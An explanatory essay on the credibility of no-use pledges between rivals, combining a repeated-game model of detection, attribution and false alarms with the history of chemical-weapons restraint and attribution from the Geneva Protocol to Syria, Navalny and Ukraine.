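# Can rivals credibly promise not to use a capability that is hard to detect?

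## What a no-use pledge is, and why hidden use makes it hard to believe

In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other that neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for its own country's firms, but both kept their hackers. Such a break-in can go unnoticed for months or years, and a victim who notices may never find out who was behind it, so each government had reason to doubt that the other would keep its word.

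A *no-use pledge* is a competitor's promise not to use a capability that it has or could get. Governments have made such pledges about poison gas and hacking, political parties about fake accounts, and AI companies about their own models. The competitors would all be better off if everyone abstained, but each would do better still if it used the capability while the others abstained. The same is true of most bargains between rivals, such as fishing quotas. Hidden use adds a further difficulty, because a breach may leave so little trace that the other side never learns of it, or constantly suspects it without ever being sure.

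A pledge is *credible* if the other side has good reason to expect the promiser to keep it, either because keeping it serves the promiser's interests or because a breach would be discovered and leave the promiser worse off. A sincere government may still lack credibility if its rival cannot tell it apart from an insincere one.

*Detection* means finding out that a forbidden use has happened. *Attribution* means establishing who was responsible, well enough to act on it. A state can detect an attack without being able to attribute it. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into secure American military networks in the early 2000s. The hackers took Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and schematics for a NASA Mars orbiter. The United States knew about the theft but did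 not retaliate because, according to the article, it could not attribute the attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation with several potential attackers and one defender, who sees only a noisy signal of who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. In the model, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't attribute the additional attacks.

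*Verification*, finally, is agreed or independent checking that the promiser is keeping the promise. Inspectors do it, and so do satellites and auditors.

### Having a capability and using it

Some arms-control treaties limit what a state may own, and others limit how it may use what it owns. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of why hostile states sign such treaties, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including both kinds as well as rules about where weapons and troops may go.

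A no-use pledge forbids using a capability but lets each side keep it. Such a pledge is usually harder to check than a ban on possession, which gives inspectors an object to look for. A battleship sits in the dockyard for years, so a spy who misses it in March can find it in June. Use is an event that may be over before anyone looks, and a cheater who already has the capability needs no build-up that might reveal the plan. But a no-use pledge is easy to make because nobody has to scrap anything. Violations can also be easier to punish than under a possession ban, at least when the victim knows who cheated, because the side that abstained still has the means to respond in kind.

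### A small model of a pledge

Suppose two rivals meet again and again. In each round, each of them either abstains from the forbidden capability or secretly uses it. The model needs five quantities:

- *c* is what each earns per round while both abstain.
- *t* is what one side earns in a round when it cheats alone.
- *d* is what each earns per round once the pact has collapsed and both use the capability freely.
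- *δ* (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future counts. A payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff now. It is low when the players are impatient, or when the contest may soon end.
- *p* is the chance that the rival catches a cheater in the round when it cheats.

If *t* > *c* > *d* and the pact ends for good once one side catches the other cheating, the temptation to cheat is *t* − *c*, the extra profit from cheating for one round.

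Keeping the promise for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1−δ). Life after a collapse is worth d/(1−δ) by the same sum. A collapse that begins next round therefore costs δ(c−d)/(1−δ), seen from today. A cheater gains t − c immediately and runs a risk *p* of bringing that cost on itself, so keeping the promise pays if

p × δ(c−d)/(1−δ) ≥ t − c

or, rearranged,

**p ≥ (1−δ)(t−c) / (δ(c−d))**

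(A side that gets away with cheating could of course do it again. But the next round looks exactly like this one, so if a single act of cheating doesn't pay, a habit of it doesn't either.)

If c = 3, t = 5, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, an intact pact is worth 30 and a collapsed one 10. The difference is 20, or 18 when discounted by one round. Cheating brings in an extra 2, so the rival needs to catch it at least 2 times in 18, which means *p* must be at least 0.11. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can therefore keep a pact even if their detection system misses almost nine breaches in ten.

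Whether the pledge is worth keeping depends heavily on how much future rounds matter. With δ = 0.5 and everything else the same, the loss from the collapse has a present value of only 2, which is exactly what cheating gains, so *p* must be 1. If δ is any lower, even certain detection isn't enough. In a contest that happens only once, there are no later rounds to lose, so no level of detection can make the pledge worth keeping. If the rivals meet several times but both know which round is the last, the pledge fails in that round, then in the one before it because there is nothing left to protect, and so on back to the first.

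A larger payoff from cheating also makes the pledge harder to believe. If δ is again 0.9 but cheating alone earns *t* = 12, the temptation is 9 and *p* must be at least 0.5. Once *t* passes 21, even catching every breach would not deter cheating, because the cheater keeps its winnings from the round in which it cheated. A decisive advantage undermines the pledge more than the formula suggests, since a side that wins outright may never face the rounds in which its rival would have punished it.

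The length of a "round" therefore matters, since a round is the time between a breach and the other side's reaction. A cheater gains little before the pact ends if the reaction comes within days, but it may already have everything it wanted if the reaction comes after the election or the product launch.

Inspections can help by raising the chance of detection and by reducing the value of evading. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) sets out a framework that includes both effects. A cheater who has to stay hidden may cheat on a smaller scale, and if that cuts *t* from 5 to 4, the *p* required in the first example halves.

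The remaining term, *c* − *d*, is the pact's value to its members. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers currently show little interest in arms control partly because their leaders do not think the lack of an agreement hurts them much. If they think *d* is nearly as good as *c*, the required *p* rises sharply, and better inspectors would do little to lower it.

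### False alarms

A side that has kept its promise may still look guilty because an innocent event resembled a forbidden one or an analyst misread the evidence. A *false alarm* is a finding that a side cheated when it had kept its promise.

Let *q* be the chance per round that a false alarm ends an honest pact. The pact is now worth less to begin with, because it may not last. The advantage of an intact pact over a collapsed one shrinks from (c−d)/(1−δ) to (c−d)/(1−δ+δq). Honesty also protects less than it did, since an honest player runs the risk *q* anyway and cheating only raises that risk from *q* to *p*. (Here *p* covers every way in which a round of cheating might end the pact.) Putting the two together gives

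**p − q ≥ (t−c)(1−δ+δq) / (δ(c−d))**

With a false-alarm rate of one in twenty (q = 0.05) and the first set of numbers, the detection rate *p* that the pledge needs nearly doubles, from 0.11 to about 0.21. At that false-alarm rate, two honest rivals have slightly worse than even odds of still having a pact after fourteen rounds. With the larger prize, t = 12, the required *p* rises from 0.5 to about 0.78.

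Being quicker to accuse raises *p*, but it also raises *q*. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) criticised grading verification by a single number. In 1979 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence". O'Neill pointed out that anyone can reach 100 per cent on that scale by declaring a violation however weak the evidence. A useful grade needs both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the user still has to choose how much evidence to demand before accusing.

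How much an observer should believe an alarm also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival is cheating, and the system raises an alarm 21% of the time if the rival is cheating (p = 0.21) and 5% of the time if it isn't (q = 0.05). An alarm is then about four times as likely if the rival is guilty, which raises the observer's estimate to roughly one in three, so most such alarms would still be false. Someone who distrusted the rival from the start would conclude from the same alarm that it probably is cheating, and O'Neill argues that both observers may be reasoning correctly.

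O'Neill also concluded that a better verification system can leave the inspecting side less sure what an alarm means. Because the rival knows the system has improved, it is less likely to cheat, which makes an innocent explanation more plausible when suspicious evidence does turn up. Uncertainty after an alarm may therefore be a sign that deterrence is working.

If the pledge works perfectly, nobody cheats and both sides know it, so every alarm is false. It is then unclear why either side would act on an alarm.

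*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) answers this question for cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. In the model, each firm can see the market price but not how much its rivals produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when customers buy less. The firms agree on a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it for any reason, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

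In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so each one knows that the low price came from weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they let the low price pass, overproducing would carry no penalty and every firm would start to overproduce. No single firm gains by holding back while the others compete, so they will carry out the threat.

Honest parties suffer considerably under this arrangement. In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, firms compare prices weekly, and the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger each week. The result is about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks, so firms that never broke their agreement would spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. The wars hurt all firms alike because firms in this model have no way to single out a suspect.

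Still, honest players do better under a temporary war than under the permanent one that earlier theory prescribed and the small model above assumes. Suppose an alarm suspends the pact for ten rounds instead of ending it. With q = 0.05 and the first set of numbers, the pact is then worth about 25.5 to an honest player, compared with 23.8 if an alarm ends it for good. But a temporary war also punishes cheaters less, so the required chance of detection, *p*, rises from 0.21 to 0.27.

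Some evidence suggests that people lean this way when they play such games. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had subjects play a repeated game of cooperation in which chance sometimes changed the move a player had intended. When cooperation could be sustained, the successful strategies involved letting a first offence go, and many also involved trying to return to cooperation after punishing. But the subjects risked very little by being patient, and a government that lets a first offence go may risk much more.

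### "After Detection—What?"

In the model, catching a cheater ends the pact automatically. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought his contemporaries were skipping this step from detection to consequences. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the case to a wider audience the following year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article's central claim that even a very high chance of detection won't stop a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

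In the model, *p* is the product of the probabilities that the rival detects a breach, attributes it once detected, and responds once it has attributed it. If the rival detects 80 per cent of breaches, attributes half of those, and has the will to respond to a quarter of the ones it attributes, *p* is 0.1, and the pledge fails even with the first set of numbers, which required 0.11. A government that spends all its effort on sensors improves only detection, which is already the most likely of the three steps to succeed.

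Iklé distinguished responses that restore the situation before the treaty from responses that leave the violator worse off than that. He thought restoration was a weak deterrent because the violator would reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even". This is a little too strong, because a cheater returned to its earlier position still loses the benefits of the pact, and that loss hurts if the benefits were large. But it is right about any violator that never valued the pact much. Leaving the cheater worse off than before the treaty lowers its *d*. In the first example, cutting the cheater's *d* from 1 to 0 lowers the required *p* from 0.11 to about 0.07. This response also burdens the injured side with what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" of higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

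Iklé doubted that governments would often make it, because the world soon forgets a violation and the injured party may have other plans with the violator that it doesn't want to spoil. Forty years later, Roberts found many more institutions for dealing with violations than Iklé had foreseen, but also some new reasons for inaction. In a treaty with many members, a breach may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and East Asian states showed as little interest in doing so with Iraq. Roberts also noticed that governments can find it more convenient to dispute the United States' evidence than to join in punishing the violator. When a capability is hard to detect, the evidence of its use will nearly always be open to dispute.

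### Why rivals don't simply let each other look

If *p* is too low, the obvious remedy is to let the other side inspect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom do this. They argue that most weapons are not inherently invisible, so a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

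Inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. This is called the *transparency–security trade-off*. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where its gates are.

The model has a monitoring state A and a state B that might arm. In each period A either takes some costly action against B (an invasion, sanctions, an arms build-up of its own) or offers it a peaceful settlement. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed at once, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is low while B stays closed and higher if B opens up. A deal without inspections can survive if

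δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

*S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict, *W* is what B could expect once armed, and *V* is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The left-hand side is the most that A can offer B for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that B loses that reward if it cheats. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. This is the same comparison as in the small model, with the rewards made explicit.

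This sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If spies and satellites already meet it, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. If not, B has to open up, and τ then also has a maximum, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. Above that maximum, A learns so much that it would rather attack or out-arm B than stick to the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. When each additional bit of openness reveals a lot of military information, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even though both want the deal.

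Coe and Vaynman show that in their model a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation, if inspection revealed nothing of military value. In the small model, by contrast, a large enough prize makes cheating worthwhile even when detection is perfect. The models differ because Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, so that A can react before B has armed very far, whereas the small model gives the cheater one full round of advantage. For a capability that can settle a contest in one use, the small model seems right. Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful arming becomes public at once, since a state with new weapons wants its rival to know. Someone who has secretly swayed an election or copied a rival's designs would rather keep it hidden. The λ on the left-hand side then drops out, and the deal depends entirely on detection.

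They also leave out false alarms, and acknowledge in a note that the more likely these are, the harder a deal is to sustain.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical periods, of which Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is the most striking. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. Observers at the time usually inferred that it had something to hide, and on Coe and Vaynman's account it was hiding how Saddam Hussein stayed alive. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in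 to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally in their appendix that a state without a deal stays closed even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a fight, so secrecy is poor evidence of cheating. They also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, which is harder to accept as it stands because it assumes that the war was about the weapons.

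Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in plain view, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one, so the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories were dual use, meaning that the same plant could serve civilian or military purposes, and an observer outside the gates couldn't tell which it was serving. Inspection would have worked, as it had in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, but Britain refused it. British stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and Britain feared that France would lose faith in its guarantees if it saw how little there was.

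The Cold War is closer to an experiment, because the same two rivals negotiated about similar weapons under changing conditions. Talks in 1964 on freezing strategic arsenals failed. The SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Mobile intermediate-range missiles could be hidden from satellites, so a treaty on those needed inspectors. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The 1987 treaty instead used more limited inspections and a sensor at the gate of a missile factory, designed to reveal only whether a departing missile was of the banned type.

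The three episodes cover almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety. They show that officials worried about the trade-off and that the outcomes were consistent with it, but they don't rule out that something else would have blocked a deal anyway. The factory sensor episode is probably the most useful for no-use pledges, because it shows that the severity of the trade-off can change and that a well-designed narrow check can succeed where a broad one fails. A neutral inspector who reports only "complying" or "not complying" would also avoid the trade-off, if both sides could trust the inspector to be honest and to keep spies off the team.

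### What the models leave out

The account so far leaves out conscience. Some people keep promises because they promised, or because they find the forbidden thing repugnant. Their reluctance to cheat lowers *t* and makes them more likely to abstain. It adds much less to their credibility, because the rival can't see it and has heard many people falsely claim to feel it.

*Domestic law* is easier to see from outside. If a country makes the forbidden act a crime for its own officials, those who carry it out risk prison as well as the collapse of the pact. How much this reassures a rival depends on whether the country's prosecutors and courts would act against their own government.

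*Leaks* can take the place of inspections. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War. By Coe and Vaynman's account, the hidden parts were discovered only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. If a dozen people know about a breach and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance per round of talking, the chance that at least one of them talks in a given round is 0.11, which is as high as the first example required. A capability that two or three loyal people can operate is more worrying because a leak is less likely.

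In the small model, each side also knows the other's payoffs. Vaynman argues that doubt about those payoffs can help the two sides reach a deal. A state that is sure its adversary would cheat won't sign an agreement. If political upheaval on the other side makes it less sure, a deal with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. The two governments signed the missile treaty three months later.

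Often nobody is sure whether the capability works, either. Suppose it has an even chance of earning the cheater 12 and otherwise earns only the usual 3. The expected temptation then falls from 9 to 4.5, and the required *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Doubts about effectiveness therefore make a pledge easier to keep. But they also make a breach harder to notice, because a victim who doesn't know how the capability affects a contest cannot infer from a loss that it was used.

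## Chemical weapons: open use in war and covert poisoning

Members of the Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, promise not to use poison gas or germ weapons against each other in war. The Protocol still allows them to develop, make and store unlimited amounts of gas, and it has no provision for inspections. By April 2025 it had 146 members.

The delegates had come to Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and the United States proposed a ban on exporting gas. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that many war gases also had commercial uses, and the delegates had no good way to tell a legitimate shipment from a military one. A trade ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry unable to respond in kind to a rival that made its own gas. The League of Nations' military advisers had already concluded in 1920 that limits on peacetime production would not keep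 gas out of a war. The delegates settled instead for a promise not to use gas in war.

That promise held only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as contractual language. It gave no protection to states outside the Protocol, to colonies or to insurgents. If one side broke it, the other could answer with gas, so the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. Many governments spelled out this right to retaliate when they joined. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol would not bind France towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke its terms, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an analysis by the American non-profit NTI.

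These reservations probably made the pledge more credible between equals. Troops under gas attack knew about it within hours and usually knew whose guns were firing at them, so detection and attribution were nearly certain. The victim could then retaliate with weapons it already had.

### Why the main powers did not gas each other's armies

Gas killed more than 100,000 people in the First World War and injured many more, according to NTI. Many people at the time expected it to become a permanent feature of war (NDU Press, 2020). Yet the main powers of the Second World War did not use gas against each other's armies on any significant scale. Historians usually attribute this to fear of retaliation, military unreadiness or a moral taboo.

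It helps to set that war beside others in which one side did use gas.

| War | Had both sides joined the Protocol? | Could the victim reply in kind? | Large-scale use of gas in battle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No, Japan had not ratified | Hardly | Yes |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan and the United States, 1941–45 | No, neither had ratified | Yes | No |
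| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Yes | Hardly | Yes |

Whether countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol predicts very little about whether they used chemical weapons against each other. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined, yet Italy sprayed mustard gas from aircraft on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Japan and the United States did not use chemical weapons against each other, although neither had joined. Whether the victim could retaliate is a better predictor, and it fits all five wars.

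Five wars are too few to prove much, but Japan's conduct offers a closer comparison because the same army, with the same weapons, made opposite choices about gas. The army had secretly made poison gas since 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to authorise gas in southern China. A year later, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the army chief of staff forbade its use. The history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005) infers that the high command did not want to use gas on Western nations that could retaliate. A change of conscience within a year seems an unlikely reason.

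Fear of retaliation also deterred Germany from using its nerve agents, though that fear rested on a mistaken belief. The agents were far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but Hitler's advisers assumed that the Allies had them too. Moral revulsion can hardly explain the restraint of a government that was murdering Jews in gas chambers.

Unreadiness explains more about the early years. In 1940 Britain had little gas, and the German army was advancing too fast to want contaminated ground in front of it. These conditions lowered *t*, the payoff from cheating alone in the small model. But by 1944 both sides had very large stocks. That July, Winston Churchill dismissed moral objections and asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would help Britain. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate against Britain.

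In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that a taboo helps explain the restraint. Deterrence and military usefulness don't fully account for it, he says, because armies have accepted other weapons that were just as cruel and just as open to retaliation. On his account, governments had singled gas out as illegitimate before 1914, and later treaties kept it in a category of its own. Officers who expected never to use gas then neglected to prepare for it, so the taboo caused some of the unreadiness. Price also thinks the taboo at first protected mainly people Europeans regarded as civilised, which would explain why Italy felt free to gas Ethiopians.

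Zanders's account of the 1920s gives this some support. The League's military advisers said gas was cruel when used against soldiers, but no crueler than some other common methods of warfare. They took up the question because the press and the public cared about it. So politicians had to respond to a horror of gas that not everyone shared. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt said that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, although the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

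American restraint in the Pacific in 1945 is the hardest case to explain by fear of retaliation alone. Japan could do little to the United States in return, and American marines were dying in assaults on caves and tunnels where gas would have been effective. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* suggests that the alliance controlled American policy. Germany could still have gassed London in reply to an American attack on Japan. That reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May, and General George Marshall, the US army's chief of staff, then raised the idea of using gas. The war ended three months later, too soon to show whether the taboo would have held by itself. Fear of retaliation seems to have been the main cause of restraint, with the taboo making it easier for leaders to refuse when their generals asked to use gas.

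The Iran–Iraq war was a clearer failure of the norm. Iraq went on using gas for years after United Nations experts confirmed that it was doing so. Other governments knew Iraq was responsible, but few of them wanted Iran to win.

### Declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, replaced the contract with an unconditional promise. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, and they may not make or keep them. They may no longer answer a gas attack with gas. This removed the threat of retaliation that had probably restrained the armies of the Second World War, so the drafters needed other ways to make the promise credible.

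Each member declares its weapons and the relevant parts of its chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations. According to the American Chemical Society (ACS), they carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites on the members' lists.

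Routine inspections depend on a government's cooperation, because inspectors visit only the sites it declares. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared. In May 2026, well over a year after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, the OPCW disclosed that its staff and Syria's new authorities had found a cache of undeclared weapons, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the new government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September.

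The convention addresses hidden sites through the *challenge inspection*. Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The rules for "managed access" are a compromise between transparency and security. They let the accused cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms the inspectors enter.

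The OPCW completed a trial challenge inspection in the United States in 2001, but no member requested a real one in the convention's first quarter-century. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba accused the United States, yet neither asked for an inspection. Members probably hold back for several reasons. The accuser has to reveal something about how it knows where to look. A few days' delay may be enough to clear out a laboratory, and inspectors who then find nothing would appear to acquit a guilty state. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. And a first request will look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

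*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a gas attack on the town of Douma. An inspection might have settled whether the sites held chemical weapons, and the article questions the choice of at least one target. But an inspection would not have punished anyone for the Douma attack, which was the purpose of the strikes.

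### Syria: from "gas" to a name

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. United Nations inspectors confirmed the sarin within weeks, but their mandate did not allow them to name the attacker. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in Syria in 2014, had the same limit. A joint UN-OPCW body could name attackers, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the body's renewal in the Security Council.

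In June 2018 the convention's members took the matter to their own conference, where no state has a veto, and instructed the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), describes in detail its investigation of an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016.

The Fact-Finding Mission had already concluded that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon there (OPCW 2022). Chlorine gas soon disperses, so the team's chemists looked for its traces. They measured chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, looked for a marker of chlorine exposure in paint, and examined zinc loss from a brass valve. They also used the chemical data to test whether someone had staged the scene.

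None of this identified the attacker, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical. The team identified the attacker from how the chlorine was delivered. It combined witness statements, including interviews with spotters, with videos, satellite images, computer models and an examination of the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept since April 2017. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder near a hospital in a cave system. Only the government and its Russian ally flew helicopters in the fighting around Hama, which greatly shortened the list of possible attackers. The gas injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

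The team reviewed over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and its report came out more than nine years after the attack. It applied a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. It has no authority to convict anyone or make a final ruling that a state broke the convention. Syria's new authorities gave it full access to the country, the first time any Syrian government had cooperated with the team. In earlier reports, prepared without such help, the team attributed attacks at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma to the Syrian air force and one at Marea to Islamic State. According to the extracts in Al-Bab (2020), aircraft dropped two sarin bombs and a chlorine cylinder at Ltamenah in one week of March 2017, and the cylinder broke through a hospital roof.

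The strongest punishments for Syria's chemical attacks came before international investigators had assigned blame. American missiles hit a Syrian airbase in April 2017, three days after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The United States, Britain and France struck Syria in April 2018, one week after the attack on Douma, but the OPCW's team did not name the Syrian air force as the attacker there until January 2023. Governments that wanted to respond quickly had to act on their own intelligence, which Syria and Russia disputed. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, a penalty that a government fighting for survival could easily bear. Reports of gas attacks became rare after 2018, but Assad was winning the war by then, so the strikes may not have been the reason.

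Trials became possible only when rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In July 2026 Syria arrested a former colonel, Ahmad Habib Ali, who allegedly managed sarin stocks and supervised the making of about 20 bombs for attacks in 2013 and 2017, according to Ynet's *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026). *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (Abdulghany, 2026) urges prosecutors to charge detainees with chemical weapons crimes only if they can point to a specific incident and evidence. A finding against an air force does not by itself establish a case against one officer. An official who ordered an attack in 2013 would have had little reason to expect a Syrian court to try anyone for it thirteen years later.

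### Salisbury and Navalny

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, and OPCW laboratories confirmed this. Police traced two Russian visitors through camera footage and travel records, and Britain said they were Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denied involvement. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats.

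The expulsions did not prevent a second Novichok case. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight over Siberia. He was taken to a hospital in Berlin, and a German military laboratory identified the poison as Novichok. French and Swedish laboratories and the OPCW confirmed the result, and Russia again denied responsibility. Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and was imprisoned.

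Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024, and Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs that does not occur naturally in Russia, in samples from his body. In the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026), the five governments called poisoning "highly likely" to be the cause of death and argued that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity, since he died in its custody.

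Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that detecting the poison depended on people who smuggled samples abroad. Without those samples, the Russian account of a natural death would have been very hard to disprove. Attribution depended more on who had access to Navalny than on chemistry. Epibatidine can be made in a laboratory, so its presence doesn't point to any particular country, but few people could have given it to a closely guarded prisoner. Russian officials dismissed the findings as "necro-propaganda".

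The five governments reported Russia to the OPCW (Michigan Public, 2026). FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents the case as a result of earlier impunity. That is plausible, since Russia could bear the penalties of 2018 and 2020. But a government that sees an opponent as a threat to its survival might accept much harsher penalties, and nobody has tested how harsh they would have to be to deter it.

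### Tear gas in Ukraine

The allegations in Ukraine mostly concern CS, a tear gas that police use against crowds. Governments argued for decades about whether the Geneva Protocol covered it. The United States used CS in Vietnam and maintained that the Protocol did not apply. NTI recounts that Britain, which had considered tear gas forbidden in 1930, made an exception for CS in 1970. To get the Protocol through the Senate, the Ford administration renounced the first use of tear gas in war, except for defensive purposes such as rescuing a downed pilot. Fred Iklé, by then head of the arms control agency, told senators in 1974 that no law would stop a later president from widening the exceptions, though the political repercussions could be grave. The 1993 convention is clearer, allowing police to use riot-control agents but banning their use as a method of warfare.

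Armies and police forces can lawfully hold tear gas, so finding a stock of it does not prove a violation. Investigators have to establish where someone used it and why. In May 2024, the Kyiv Independent reported that the OPCW had judged Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked for technical help with samples from a trench near the village of Illinka, where it said a Russian drone had dropped a gas grenade on 20 September 2024. OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed the tear gas CS in those samples, and two later visits produced the same result for other incidents.

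Ukraine finished its own investigation of the September attack in November 2026 and blamed Russian troops. It also said it had documented more than 14,000 uses of munitions containing riot-control agents or toxic chemicals since 2022, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters story. Western intelligence services believe that Russian forces use the gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches, then shoot at them. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW's procedures to identify the perpetrators. The team that named attackers in Syria has a mandate only for that country.

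Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy claimed the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, while the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met the organisation's standards. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), Russia has also asked the OPCW, under the same clause that Ukraine had invoked, to send experts to examine alleged Ukrainian use.

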